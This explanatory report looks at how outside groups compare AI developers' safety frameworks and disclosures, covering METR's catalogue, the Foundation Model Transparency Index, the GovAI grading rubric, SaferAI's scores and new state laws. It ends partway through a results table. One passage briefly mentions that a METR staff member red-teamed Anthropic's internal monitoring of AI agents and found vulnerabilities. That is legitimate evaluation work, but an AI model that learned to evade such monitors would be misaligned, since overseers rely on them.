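# How watchdog groups and independent researchers compare AI developers' safety disclosures

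## What AI developers publish, and who turns it into comparisons

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, publish documents about the dangers of those models and the precautions they take. In these documents, the companies describe how they test whether a new model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, what protections they add, and when they would hold a model back. Most of this disclosure began voluntarily. A California law has required part of it since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

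AI developers' safety disclosures are long and technical, and each company organises them differently. Nonprofits, university groups and watchdog organisations read them and publish scores, letter grades, rankings and, occasionally, accusations that a company has broken a commitment. Regulators, investors and campaigners can use these results without reading the originals.

### Frameworks, system cards and pledges

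A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. By December 2025 there were twelve frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sets extracts from all of them side by side.

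OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, for each area of risk it tracks. OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. It requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches Critical, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI makes these if-then commitments before it knows what its next model will be able to do.

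A system card (or model card) is the report a developer publishes with a particular model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, Anthropic reported trials of whether the model helped novices with biological tasks, tests of how far it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and its accuracy on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. In the system card for deep research, a tool that compiles reports from the web, OpenAI wrote that versions without safeguards were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". To judge whether that finding should have triggered a safeguard, readers have to look up OpenAI's definition of the High risk level in a different document.

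Pledges are shorter and looser. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House, including promises to have inside and outside experts test their models before release and to report publicly on what the models can and cannot do. The text named no body to check on them. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks, and many of the frameworks that outsiders now compare originated with that pledge. Researchers have since examined how far companies kept both sets of promises.

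### What the law now requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made the voluntary framework a legal duty. Its central section, *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires each large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on its website. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), developers must also publish transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, and the Act extends whistleblower protections.

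The words "comply with" expose a company to a fine of up to $1 million per violation for breaking rules that it wrote itself. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promises little has few commitments it could break. The statute asks a developer to describe how it "approaches" a list of subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but lets the developer set those thresholds.

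SB 53 does not require developers to hire an outside auditor. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis of the bill as it then stood, proposed annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The legislature dropped the provision. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, predicted in February 2026 that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

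Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of large frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Act requires any developer of frontier models whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year to hire an outside auditor to check its compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that California and New York have no such requirement. Illinois's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

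New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three state laws as substantially harmonised and together as a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Providers can show that they meet these duties by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Signatories submit a framework to a regulator, the EU AI Office, whereas California requires companies to publish theirs on their websites. The Code is stricter than SB 53 about thresholds. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier beyond what the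 model has already reached.

| Instrument | Main duties for large developers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish and follow a framework; publish transparency reports; report incidents and risk assessments | From January 1, 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Supply a framework with measurable risk tiers to the EU AI Office | AI Act duties for general-purpose models from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
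| RAISE Act (New York) | Transparency, safety and reporting duties close to California's | From January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | File a disclosure statement with the state and protect whistleblowers; later, publish a framework and undergo a yearly independent audit | From January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |

These approaching dates seem to have had some effect on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, observes in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines neared. It adds that the frameworks still sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

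### Why the documents resist comparison

Companies give their safety frameworks different names, which makes it hard to find matching documents to compare. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Magic an AGI Readiness Policy, xAI a Risk Management Framework and NVIDIA a Frontier AI Risk Assessment. Other documents are harder to classify. A 2025 version of METR's catalogue, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed eleven companies with a published policy and seven Seoul signatories without one, and covered IBM and Samsung separately from both lists. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

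Developers' frameworks also cover different risks. Google DeepMind's covers weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Meta's covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, and G42's covers only biological threats and offensive hacking. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Counting the risks covered would make Cohere look about as thorough as companies that plan for catastrophe, although it focuses on other harms.

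Companies define their risk thresholds differently, even when they address the same danger. The table shows the levels at which four companies would treat a model as a serious weapons risk, based on the versions of their safety policies that METR compared in December 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Company and level | Who gets help from the model | To do what |
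|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain CBRN weapons, and deploy them |
| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
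| Microsoft, High | Experts; or medium-skilled people, for instance with a STEM education | Experts: develop a novel threat; medium-skilled people: a known one |
| Microsoft, Critical | Experts; or low-skilled people | Experts: develop a highly dangerous novel threat; low-skilled people: a known one |

OpenAI and Microsoft both have a level called High, but it is unclear from the definitions alone whether the two match. They match if OpenAI's novice is equivalent to Microsoft's STEM graduate. If the novice is closer to Microsoft's low-skilled actor, OpenAI's High corresponds to Microsoft's Critical, and a model in Microsoft's top category would be one level below the top at OpenAI.

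Developers also use different baselines to measure how much a model "helps". OpenAI compares it with what a person could do using the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, which on its face could excuse a danger that other tools already pose. Two companies could therefore get the same result from the same experiment and report it differently.

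METR's own comparison avoids some of this by checking only whether each policy contains a given element. METR found safeguards on deployment in all twelve policies, security for model weights (the files that make up a trained model) in eleven, capability thresholds in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only seven described an effort to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, without which a test can make a model look safer than it is. The tally is useful, but a policy can be counted without making a firm commitment. xAI is among the nine with thresholds, though its document sets out measures the company "may utilize", while OpenAI says it does "not deploy" a High model until the risk is under control.

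Comparisons also go out of date. METR compared version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, dated May 2025. According to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic issued version 3.0 in February 2026, two more versions in April, another in May, and later version 3.4. Anthropic has therefore published nine versions in about three years, five of them newer than the one METR compared. Any claim that one company's policy is stronger than another's needs a date and both version numbers.

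### Who stands between the company and the reader

Political scientists have a model for bodies that do this sort of work, called RIT after its three parties: regulator, intermediary and target. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, argue that a third party often stands between a regulator and the target whose behaviour it wants to change, although scholars usually describe regulation as a relation between only those two. They call this third party an intermediary and define it as any actor that works, directly or indirectly, "in conjunction with a regulator to affect the behavior of a target". It supplies something the regulator lacks, such as expertise, staff, independence or public trust.

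The regulator need not hire the intermediary or even speak to it. The arrangements the three describe include a tacit one, in which a regulator makes companies disclose something because it expects activists to use the information to apply pressure. SB 53 fits that description closely. California requires developers to publish, and nonprofits that the state never appointed read what they publish.

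The fit was poorer before 2026, when no American statute backed the frameworks and companies were in effect writing their own rules. *Exploring the formal and informal roles of regulatory intermediaries* (Brès, Mena and Salles-Djelic, 2019) offers a way to handle such cases by placing intermediaries on a scale from official, meaning endorsed by a recognised authority, to unofficial. It puts activist groups and think tanks towards the unofficial end. The groups that compare AI developers belong there too, while the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 belong at the official end.

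Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal define intermediaries broadly, including credit rating agencies, auditing firms and even government bodies. A narrower definition is more useful for AI disclosures. Here, an intermediary is a body outside the developer and the state that reads disclosures and turns them into judgments others can use. A rater is an intermediary that gives scores or grades to companies or their documents.

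An intermediary that compares companies' disclosures has only what they publish and whatever they choose to add when asked. It is easily confused with four other roles. An auditor comes from outside the company but has access to its internal records, systems or staff, and can check whether the company did what it wrote. An evaluator with model access runs its own tests on the AI system and produces evidence that the company did not write. A journalist may work from leaks and interviews, and usually pursues one story at one company instead of putting the same question to all of them. A regulator can compel a company to hand over information and seek a penalty if it refuses.

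METR is hard to classify using these distinctions. It collects developers' public policies, noting that inclusion is not endorsement and that it hopes to enable "more dialogue, comparison, and critique". It also tests models. METR's *Featured Research* page lists 22 risk assessments and model evaluations, 19 of which it labels "Partnership". The other three, labeled "No company involvement", all concern the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen. METR takes no payment for this work, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents, which is close to what an auditor does, and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. METR has also advised developers on writing the policies it collects.

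So the right label for METR depends on what it is doing. It is an evaluator when it tests a model, and it comes close to auditing when it works inside Anthropic. When it publishes its catalogue, it is a cautious intermediary. It is not a rater, because it awards no scores, but other people use its judgments, such as that IBM's summary is not a safety framework or that xAI's passage on metrics is a threshold. One advantage of combining these roles is that someone who has run dangerous-capability tests is better placed to notice when a policy is vague about them. But it also means that METR compares the documents of companies whose cooperation it needs for its other work.

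### Disclosure, answers and consequences

Bovens (2007) distinguishes accountability from transparency in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a paper about the European Union. Discussions of AI policy often treat the two as the same thing. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a single journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

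Transparency, the availability of information about what an organisation does, only gives a forum material to examine. Anyone can read a system card on a company's website, but nobody in particular has to examine it or has a right to question its authors. On Bovens's definition, the card becomes part of an accountability relationship only when a forum examines it and the company is obliged, formally or informally, to respond.

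Bovens argues that consequences must be possible, though not certain, or an actor is merely providing information. He says they can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and can come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman or audit office can expose waste but usually cannot order anyone to stop it, so it relies on parliament to press the minister. Raters of AI companies also rely on others to impose consequences, but they have less power than an audit office, which can at least demand to see financial records.

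The terms for the later stages come from Fox (2007), *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability*. Fox calls accountability "soft" when it stops at answerability, meaning that an actor must explain its conduct and face questions. It is "hard" when a bad judgment can also bring a sanction, meaning a penalty or loss for the actor. Neither answerability nor a sanction follows automatically from the stage before it. For example, a company may publish a system card that omits a test it had promised. A rater may ask why and get a reply, which is answerability, and a customer may then leave or an attorney general may sue, which is a sanction. The company may also ignore the rater's email, and nothing further may happen.

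Fox also separates "clear" transparency, which reveals how an institution behaves, from an "opaque" kind that does not. A safety framework on its own is closer to the opaque kind, because it sets out what a company intends to do. System cards show more of what the company does, though it still chooses what goes into them.

Outside groups use this material in four ways. Some measure disclosure by counting which facts about its models and practices a company has made public. Others score the text of the safety frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues did when they marked twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria. The Future of Life Institute grades whole companies, covering testing, governance and other areas as well as the framework. Watchdog groups and researchers also check particular claims or promises against the published record.

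## Measuring how much a company discloses

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers from 0 to 100, giving one point for each of 100 items of information that a developer has made public about its flagship model and its own practices. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) produce the index with colleagues at other universities, including MIT and Princeton, and have published editions in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), they aimed to encourage developers to share more and to track whether the industry was becoming more or less open.

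System cards and safety frameworks supply some of the evidence, but the index covers much more than safety, including how developers pay the workers who produce training data, how much water a training run consumed, and which government contracts are the largest.

### How a company earns a point

The original 100 indicators in the Foundation Model Transparency Index came from the academic literature on AI transparency. The researchers rewrote most of them for 2025, and the index's advisory board and other AI researchers reviewed the new list. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each indicator has a name, a one-line question, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer.

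The 2025 list has 34 "upstream" indicators on what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and how the company releases it. The remaining 36 are "downstream" and cover who uses the model, what the company forbids, and how it handles problems after release. Every indicator counts equally, so a company gets as much credit for naming its cloud provider as for publishing the results of its risk tests.

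In 2025 the team asked 23 companies to each write a report addressing all 100 indicators. Seven agreed. The team wrote reports itself for six others that it considered too significant to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. For these it used only official material, such as company websites, code repositories, papers and regulatory filings, and excluded press coverage. An AI agent searched the same sources. On average, it found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. The researchers checked its findings and decided every score themselves.

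The other ten companies received no score. Microsoft, NVIDIA and Apple were among those that declined to take part. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. A company that submits nothing may therefore go unrated, as Microsoft did, or get a very low rating, as xAI did.

Two members of the team independently score each indicator 0 or 1. In 2025, this produced 1,300 pairs of judgments for 13 companies. The scorers agreed on 89.4% of them, compared with about 85% in both earlier editions, and discussed the other 138 until they reached consensus. Some of this agreement is easy to reach because companies have disclosed nothing at all for many indicators.

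The indicator on data acquisition methods requires a developer to state how it obtains training data. Its notes list six methods, though a developer may name others: using existing public datasets, crawling the web, using data from the company's own products, licensing data, having people create it, and generating it with other models. OpenAI's answer for its o3 model repeated a sentence from the system card, which said OpenAI had trained the model on information publicly available on the internet, information it accessed through partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores this answer 0 because "the exact data acquisition methods used are unclearly stated". A reader cannot tell, for example, whether OpenAI also used data generated by other models.

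According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM received the point on the same question by naming four methods: public datasets, crawling, licensing and synthetic data. OpenAI did earn a point on the separate crawling indicator because it names its crawler, GPTBot, and explains how website owners can block it.

Companies can contest their scores. The team sends each company its scored report, even if the company did not write one itself, and allows a week for a first response. In 2025 many companies followed up with long email exchanges and video calls. They clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. These increases are large relative to the final average score of 40.69, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on how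 much effort a company puts into the process.

### Scores in the three editions

| Edition | Companies scored | Who gathered the evidence | Indicators | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The index team, from public material | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies, in reports that could include new information | Original 100 | 58 | 85 |
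| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the index team for the other six | Revised 100 | 40.69 | 95 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score any company has received. Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), which both sell mainly to other businesses, came next. Most of the best-known developers were in the middle: Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. Mistral scored 18, and xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied for last place with 14.

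Some companies' scores changed sharply from one edition to the next. Meta's fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, while IBM's rose from 64 to 95.

There does not appear to be a 2026 edition yet. At the end of July 2026, the project page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still listed the December 2025 results as the latest. A citation dated 2026 refers to the version of the same paper that Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The latest scores therefore predate SB 53 and penalties under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which Wan and colleagues expect will raise scores in the next edition.

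### What companies keep to themselves

Training data is the most opaque subject. Companies earned an average of 15% of the available points for describing the properties of their data, such as its size and languages, and eight of the 13 earned none. The average was 31% for explaining how they acquired the data. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to withhold this information. Companies also scored low on computing power, averaging 26%. Ten disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models.

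Companies are also secretive about what happens after they release a model. They earned 25% of the points for data on how people use their models and 29% for information on the models' impact, such as which enterprises and governments use them. They earned 69% for acceptable use policies, which set out what customers may not do, but a company needs to publish such a policy anyway if it wants to enforce it.

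Companies disclose more about their models' capabilities than about their risks. Twelve published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Five named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose less about risks because good capability results help sell a model, whereas publishing its risks may expose the company to lawsuits.

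Scores also differed widely by type of customer. The four developers that sell mainly to other businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) averaged 68. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that focus on consumers, Meta and Midjourney, averaged 22.5. Wan and colleagues argue that business customers demand more information because a firm that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks.

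This explanation is plausible, but the two groups also differ in who wrote their reports. All four business-facing companies wrote their own, while only two of the seven mixed ones did. Among the seven companies that wrote their own, the business-facing ones still averaged 68 and the other three (Google, Meta and OpenAI) about 36, so this difference does not account for the whole gap. However, the business-facing lead comes from only three companies, which may be open for other reasons. The fourth, Amazon, scored 39, slightly below Google.

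### How much of the change over time is real

The average score rose by 21 points between 2023 and 2024. The team used the same 100 indicators in both years, so a change in the questions cannot explain the rise, but it gathered evidence differently. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked 19 developers to submit reports, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) records that 14 did so.

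Those companies could use their reports to publish information they had never disclosed before, and on average they did so for 16.6 indicators. If each of these disclosures earned a point, they would account for about 17 of the average 58 points. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information made up roughly half of the total. The 2024 reports mark whether the information for each indicator is new. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), for example, marks the size of IBM's training data, 2.5 trillion tokens, as not new.

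The public did learn more as a result, so the rise was partly real. But much of the new information answered the index's own questions. Several companies, for example, clarified that they had not used human labour to create training data, which they may never have been asked to state before. Because the scores were based on what a diligent outsider could find in 2023 and on what companies were willing to disclose when asked in 2024, the rise doesn't show whether companies also became more open in their ordinary publications.

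The 17-point fall in the average score in 2025 is even harder to interpret, because the team changed the companies, the indicators and the way it gathered evidence. The change of companies accounts for roughly two-thirds of the fall. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell five or six points, from about 55 to 49, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

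Part of even that smaller fall may be due to the new set of indicators. Only nine of the 100 are unchanged from 2024, while 36 are adapted from older ones and 55 are new. Many became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for an incomplete description of its model's capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised during the later stages of training. Other indicators became easier to satisfy. Companies now have to name only their five largest sources of data, and can earn some points by explaining that another party, such as a cloud provider, holds the information. It is unclear how far these changes offset each other.

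Companies also participated less in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral had written their own reports in 2024, but the team wrote them in 2025. Reports written by companies scored 54 on average, and those written by the team scored 25. This is partly because companies can disclose information that outsiders cannot find, such as how they organise their staff. But the companies that wrote no report also seem to be less open in general. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that concern inherently public information, such as whether a company has released its model's weights. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of 6, and the others averaged 3.5.

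The best evidence of a real decline comes from comparing what the same company disclosed on the same subject in 2024 and 2025. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power. Neither company disclosed the same information in 2025. Meta disclosed both the type and number of chips it used in 2024, but in 2025 it disclosed only the type and published no technical report for Llama 4. Mistral's score, however, fell at least partly because the team assessed a model with downloadable weights in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

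Six companies appear in all three editions. The table lists their scores in the first and latest editions, and how far each score fell in the latest.

| Company | 2023 | 2025 | Fall from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | Less than 10 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | 5 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | 6 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | 14 |
| Meta | 54 | 31 | 29 |

All six companies' scores rose in 2024 and fell in 2025. Their average rose from 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025, but AI21 Labs and Amazon account for the whole gain. The average for the other four fell from 44.5 to about 38 over the same period.

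The companies' ranking is more reliable than the size of these changes, because each edition judged all six on the same indicators. Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second of the six in 2023 and now rank last and second to last. The change in how evidence was collected does not explain their fall. The researchers had to search for everything in 2023, but both companies wrote their own reports in 2025, which should have helped them.

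### Why a transparency score is not a safety score

Going by the wording of some indicators, a company can earn points for disclosure even if its safety results are bad. If a company tested a new model before release, found that it readily helps novices make biological weapons, published the finding and released the model anyway, it would earn a point for evaluating risks before release and disclosing the results. It could earn another for publishing its risk thresholds, even if it had set them so high that no model would ever reach them, and a third for reporting that its safeguards hardly worked.

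The index already treats training data this way. One indicator covers the pay, location and legal protections of the people who produce a developer's data. Under the indicator's notes, a developer earns the point even "if the developer discloses that it is not aware of data laborer practices". IBM earned the points for three indicators on human-generated data by stating that it had acquired none. It earned another by naming the type of payment it makes to three data suppliers and explaining that its contract with a fourth forbids disclosure. These rules are sensible for measuring disclosure, because readers learn something from an admission of ignorance, but earning the point doesn't show whether the workers are well treated.

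A company can behave only so badly and still score well on the index, because some indicators require that a practice exists, such as a reward programme for people who report flaws in the model, or a body that reviews important issues before release. A company that ran no risk tests and openly admitted it would apparently get nothing for risk evaluation. However, the index does not measure how good these practices are.

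A careful company can also score badly if it keeps its precautions private. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said the information was proprietary. Google argued that exact figures for computing power could help competitors, and could create security risks if bad actors used them to reverse-engineer its models. Google loses the points even if it is right about some of this.

Safety also makes up a small part of the total. Ten of the 100 indicators fall under risks and model mitigations, and a few related ones appear elsewhere. Writer came second overall in 2025 but earned only four of these ten points, while Anthropic and OpenAI, which ranked far below it, earned seven each. Writer ranked higher because it earned more points on other subjects, including all nine for computing power, where Anthropic and OpenAI earned none. The overall ranking can therefore mislead readers who use it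 to compare safety disclosures.

IBM led on these ten indicators, with nine points. It earned the point for disclosing risk thresholds, although METR did not count its document as a safety framework. But IBM may have less to lose from openness than its larger rivals. IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million. Wan and colleagues observe that developers are most secretive about computing power for the models that probably used the most of it. If models trained with more computing power also tend to be more capable, the index has the least information about the models that could do the most harm.

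Outsiders often cannot verify the safety results that companies disclose. Of the four companies that published risk results at release, only IBM also provided the code and prompts that would let others repeat the tests.

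## Scoring the text of safety frameworks

Some raters score only the text of a company's safety framework, against a list of good practices. They do this to judge whether the company has promised to do enough about the risks it describes, which a count of its disclosures can't show.

### A rubric for others to apply

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed one of the first such lists in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. All three worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Their rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators that spell out the criteria.

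| Question | Criteria | Examples of what a grader would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness | Does evidence support the company's reasoning? Does the framework leave a safety margin? |
| Will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment | Does the company have the skills and money? Can the product team interfere? |
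| Can outsiders check? | Transparency, external scrutiny | Are the commitments clear? Do third parties audit how the company carries them out? |

An A means any further improvement would be marginal, and an F means almost every part needs work. The grades also reflect effort, with a C given to a framework that shows effort "just short of commensurate with the stakes".

Alaga and colleagues graded only five hypothetical frameworks and left the grading of real ones to governments, researchers and civil society. They suggested three ways to do it. In a survey, independent experts, preferably more than 20, would each grade every criterion. In a Delphi study, the experts would also discuss their reasons at a workshop and could then change their grades. In an audit, a third party would see confidential documents and interview staff.

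"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" describes audits as particularly useful for four of its seven criteria: credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment. A grader who has only the published text would therefore have to guess at much of the rubric. For example, a framework can state that the developer's safety staff are independent of the product team, but a reader can't confirm this from the document.

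Alaga and colleagues also advise against a single overall grade, because some criteria matter more than others. A framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else "would not be praiseworthy". For graders who want one number anyway, they suggest multiplying the weighted scores for the three groups of criteria. A very low score in any group then pulls the overall score down sharply, whereas an average can hide it. But the weights in their formula don't affect the ranking, because doubling one doubles every framework's overall score.

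### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI, the French nonprofit behind the study of twelve frameworks mentioned earlier, does give each company a single number, calculated by averaging. It first rated AI companies in October 2024. In July 2025 it released ratings of twelve companies on 65 criteria, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. Stelling and colleagues published the full study that December.

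They wanted criteria more specific than "robustness", so each of the 65 has a checklist of practices that a framework should contain. The criteria come from an earlier paper by Siméon Campos and colleagues, which adapted risk management from aviation, nuclear power and banking to AI. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification:** how the company decides which dangers to watch for, and how it works out the steps by which each could lead to harm.
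- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk the company will accept, and how it measures whether it is within that limit.
- **Risk treatment:** the company's security, its safeguards against misuse and loss of control, and its checks that these keep working.
- **Risk governance:** who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and what the company reports to outsiders.

The second dimension follows a series of steps that is standard in older industries. A company first sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, such as a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. It then chooses a measure of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test, and a measure of how well its safeguards work, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses. When the danger passes a set level, the safeguards must reach a set level too. If they can't,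 the company should stop development or release until they can. SaferAI scores each step separately.

Every criterion gets one of seven scores:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | The framework doesn't mention the subject |
| 10% | It barely acknowledges it |
| 25% | It covers part of it, with little detail |
| 50% | It gives moderate detail, with important gaps |
| 75% | It gives substantial detail, with minor gaps |
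| 90% | It covers the subject comprehensively |
| 100% | It meets the highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller at the ends because Stelling and colleagues think distinguishing no mention from a bare mention takes more precision than distinguishing two middling answers. Their descriptions of the upper scores refer to "implementation", which can mislead. Semafor, for example, reported that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in exemplary fashion. SaferAI read only the frameworks, so even a perfect score would reflect only a written commitment.

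One researcher initially scored the first three dimensions, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score for sound reasoning and consistency between companies. SaferAI published all 780 scores (12 frameworks on 65 criteria), each with quotations from the framework, an explanation and suggestions for improvement. The explanations and suggestions total more than 100,000 words, for frameworks that total a little over 100 pages.

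Anyone who doubts a score can therefore look up the sentence behind it. It is harder to tell how much the scores depend on the scorer. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has two people score each indicator independently, so their rate of agreement can be calculated. SaferAI's process doesn't allow this because its reviewers started from a colleague's score. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between scores of 25% and 50% isn't always clear and that reasonable evaluators might disagree.

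### From a sentence to an overall score

One criterion on the checklist is whether a company has defined its risk tolerance, at least in words, for every type of risk it covers. The definition can be a figure, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage, or a description of a scenario.

Meta's framework lists "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent" in each of its risk areas, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. SaferAI gave it 75%, the highest of the twelve. xAI gives a figure for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but sets no tolerance for loss of control, so it received 50%. Google DeepMind received 10%. It refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either term, and explicitly declines to set a tolerance for misalignment.

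The next table shows how Meta's 75% contributes to its overall score. Meta scored 10% and 0% on two neighbouring criteria, which assess whether the tolerance also includes probabilities.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the three criteria on defining a tolerance | (75 + 10 + 0) ÷ 3 | 28% |
| Combine with the process for setting it, where Meta scored 0% | 0.80 × 28 + 0.20 × 0 | 22% |
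| Combine with how Meta puts the tolerance into practice, where it scored 29% | 0.35 × 22 + 0.65 × 29 | 27% |
| Average the four dimensions | (23 + 27 + 20 + 15) ÷ 4 | 21% |

Every company's overall score is the average of its four category scores. Anthropic scored 26% for identification, 21% for analysis, 41% for treatment and 49% for governance, which average to 34%. In that average, Anthropic's higher governance score offsets its low score for risk analysis. Alaga and colleagues avoided a single grade because of this kind of offsetting.

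SaferAI applies weights at several levels, so some criteria count far more than others. Covering the main risks in the research literature is worth 5% of the total score, and defining a risk tolerance in words is worth about 2.3%. A promise not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators is worth less than 0.2%, so the zero that all twelve companies scored on it barely lowered their totals.

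A single judgment can also decide a close ranking. Meta scored 75% on the tolerance criterion and Google DeepMind scored 10%. That difference accounts for about 1.5 points overall, more than the gap between the two companies' totals.

### What the twelve frameworks scored

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
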